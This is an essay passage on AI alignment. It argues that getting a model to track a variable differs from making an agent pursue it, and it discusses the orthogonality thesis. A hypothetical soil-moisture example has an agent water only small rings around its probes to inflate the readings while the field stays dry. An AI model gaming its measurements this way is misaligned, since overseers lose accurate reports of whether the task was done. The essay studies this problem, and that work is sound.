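Making a model track a variable is a separate task from telling an agent to pursue it. The difficulty of tracking depends on how remote the variable is, and better pretraining often reduces it. How hard it is to specify the variable as a goal depends on how many other variables agree with it on the available labels. Better pretraining doesn't necessarily make this easier, because a model that represents the world more accurately may also represent sensor readings and human beliefs more accurately, and these are the variables an agent is most likely to pursue instead of the intended one.

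The strong orthogonality thesis compares agents that already have the goal, so it does not cover how hard it is to specify one. Arbital lists as a separate claim that there is a practical way to give an advanced agent a chosen goal. The thesis could be true for an agent that wants diamonds even if nobody ever learned how to build one.

An agent that has to keep a field moist might receive readings from probes in the soil. In ordinary weather, the readings, the moisture beside the probes and the moisture across the whole field rise and fall together, so a head trained on any of them will look accurate. But an agent that optimises the readings can water a small ring around each probe and leave the rest of the field dry. Another million labels from ordinary weather would hardly help prevent this. A few measurements between the probes, taken after someone has watered only the rings, would reveal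 the difference, but the designer has to think to take them.
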